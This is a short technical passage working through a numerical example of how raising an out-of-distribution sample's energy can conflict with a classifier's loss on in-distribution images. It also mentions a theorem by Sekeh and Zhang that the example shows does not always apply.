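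Suppose a car in snow has probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for car, truck and bus, and a deer has 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The first factor, (0.4, −0.2, −0.2) · (0.58, 0.21, 0.21), is then about 0.15. If the features are similar, the product is positive, and raising the deer's energy increases the car's loss. This happens because the network raises the deer's energy mainly by lowering its "car" logit, which also lowers the "car" logit of the car in snow. For a truck in snow with the same confidence, the first factor is about −0.07, so the same step reduces the truck's loss. If the deer's features are more like a car's than a truck's or a bus's, and all three classes are equally common, the harm to cars outweighs the benefit to trucks and buses. The two goals then conflict, and the theorem doesn't apply.

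Sekeh and Zhang leave tests on standard benchmarks to future work. Such tests could also measure the sign of this product in real networks, which would show how often the two goals agree.
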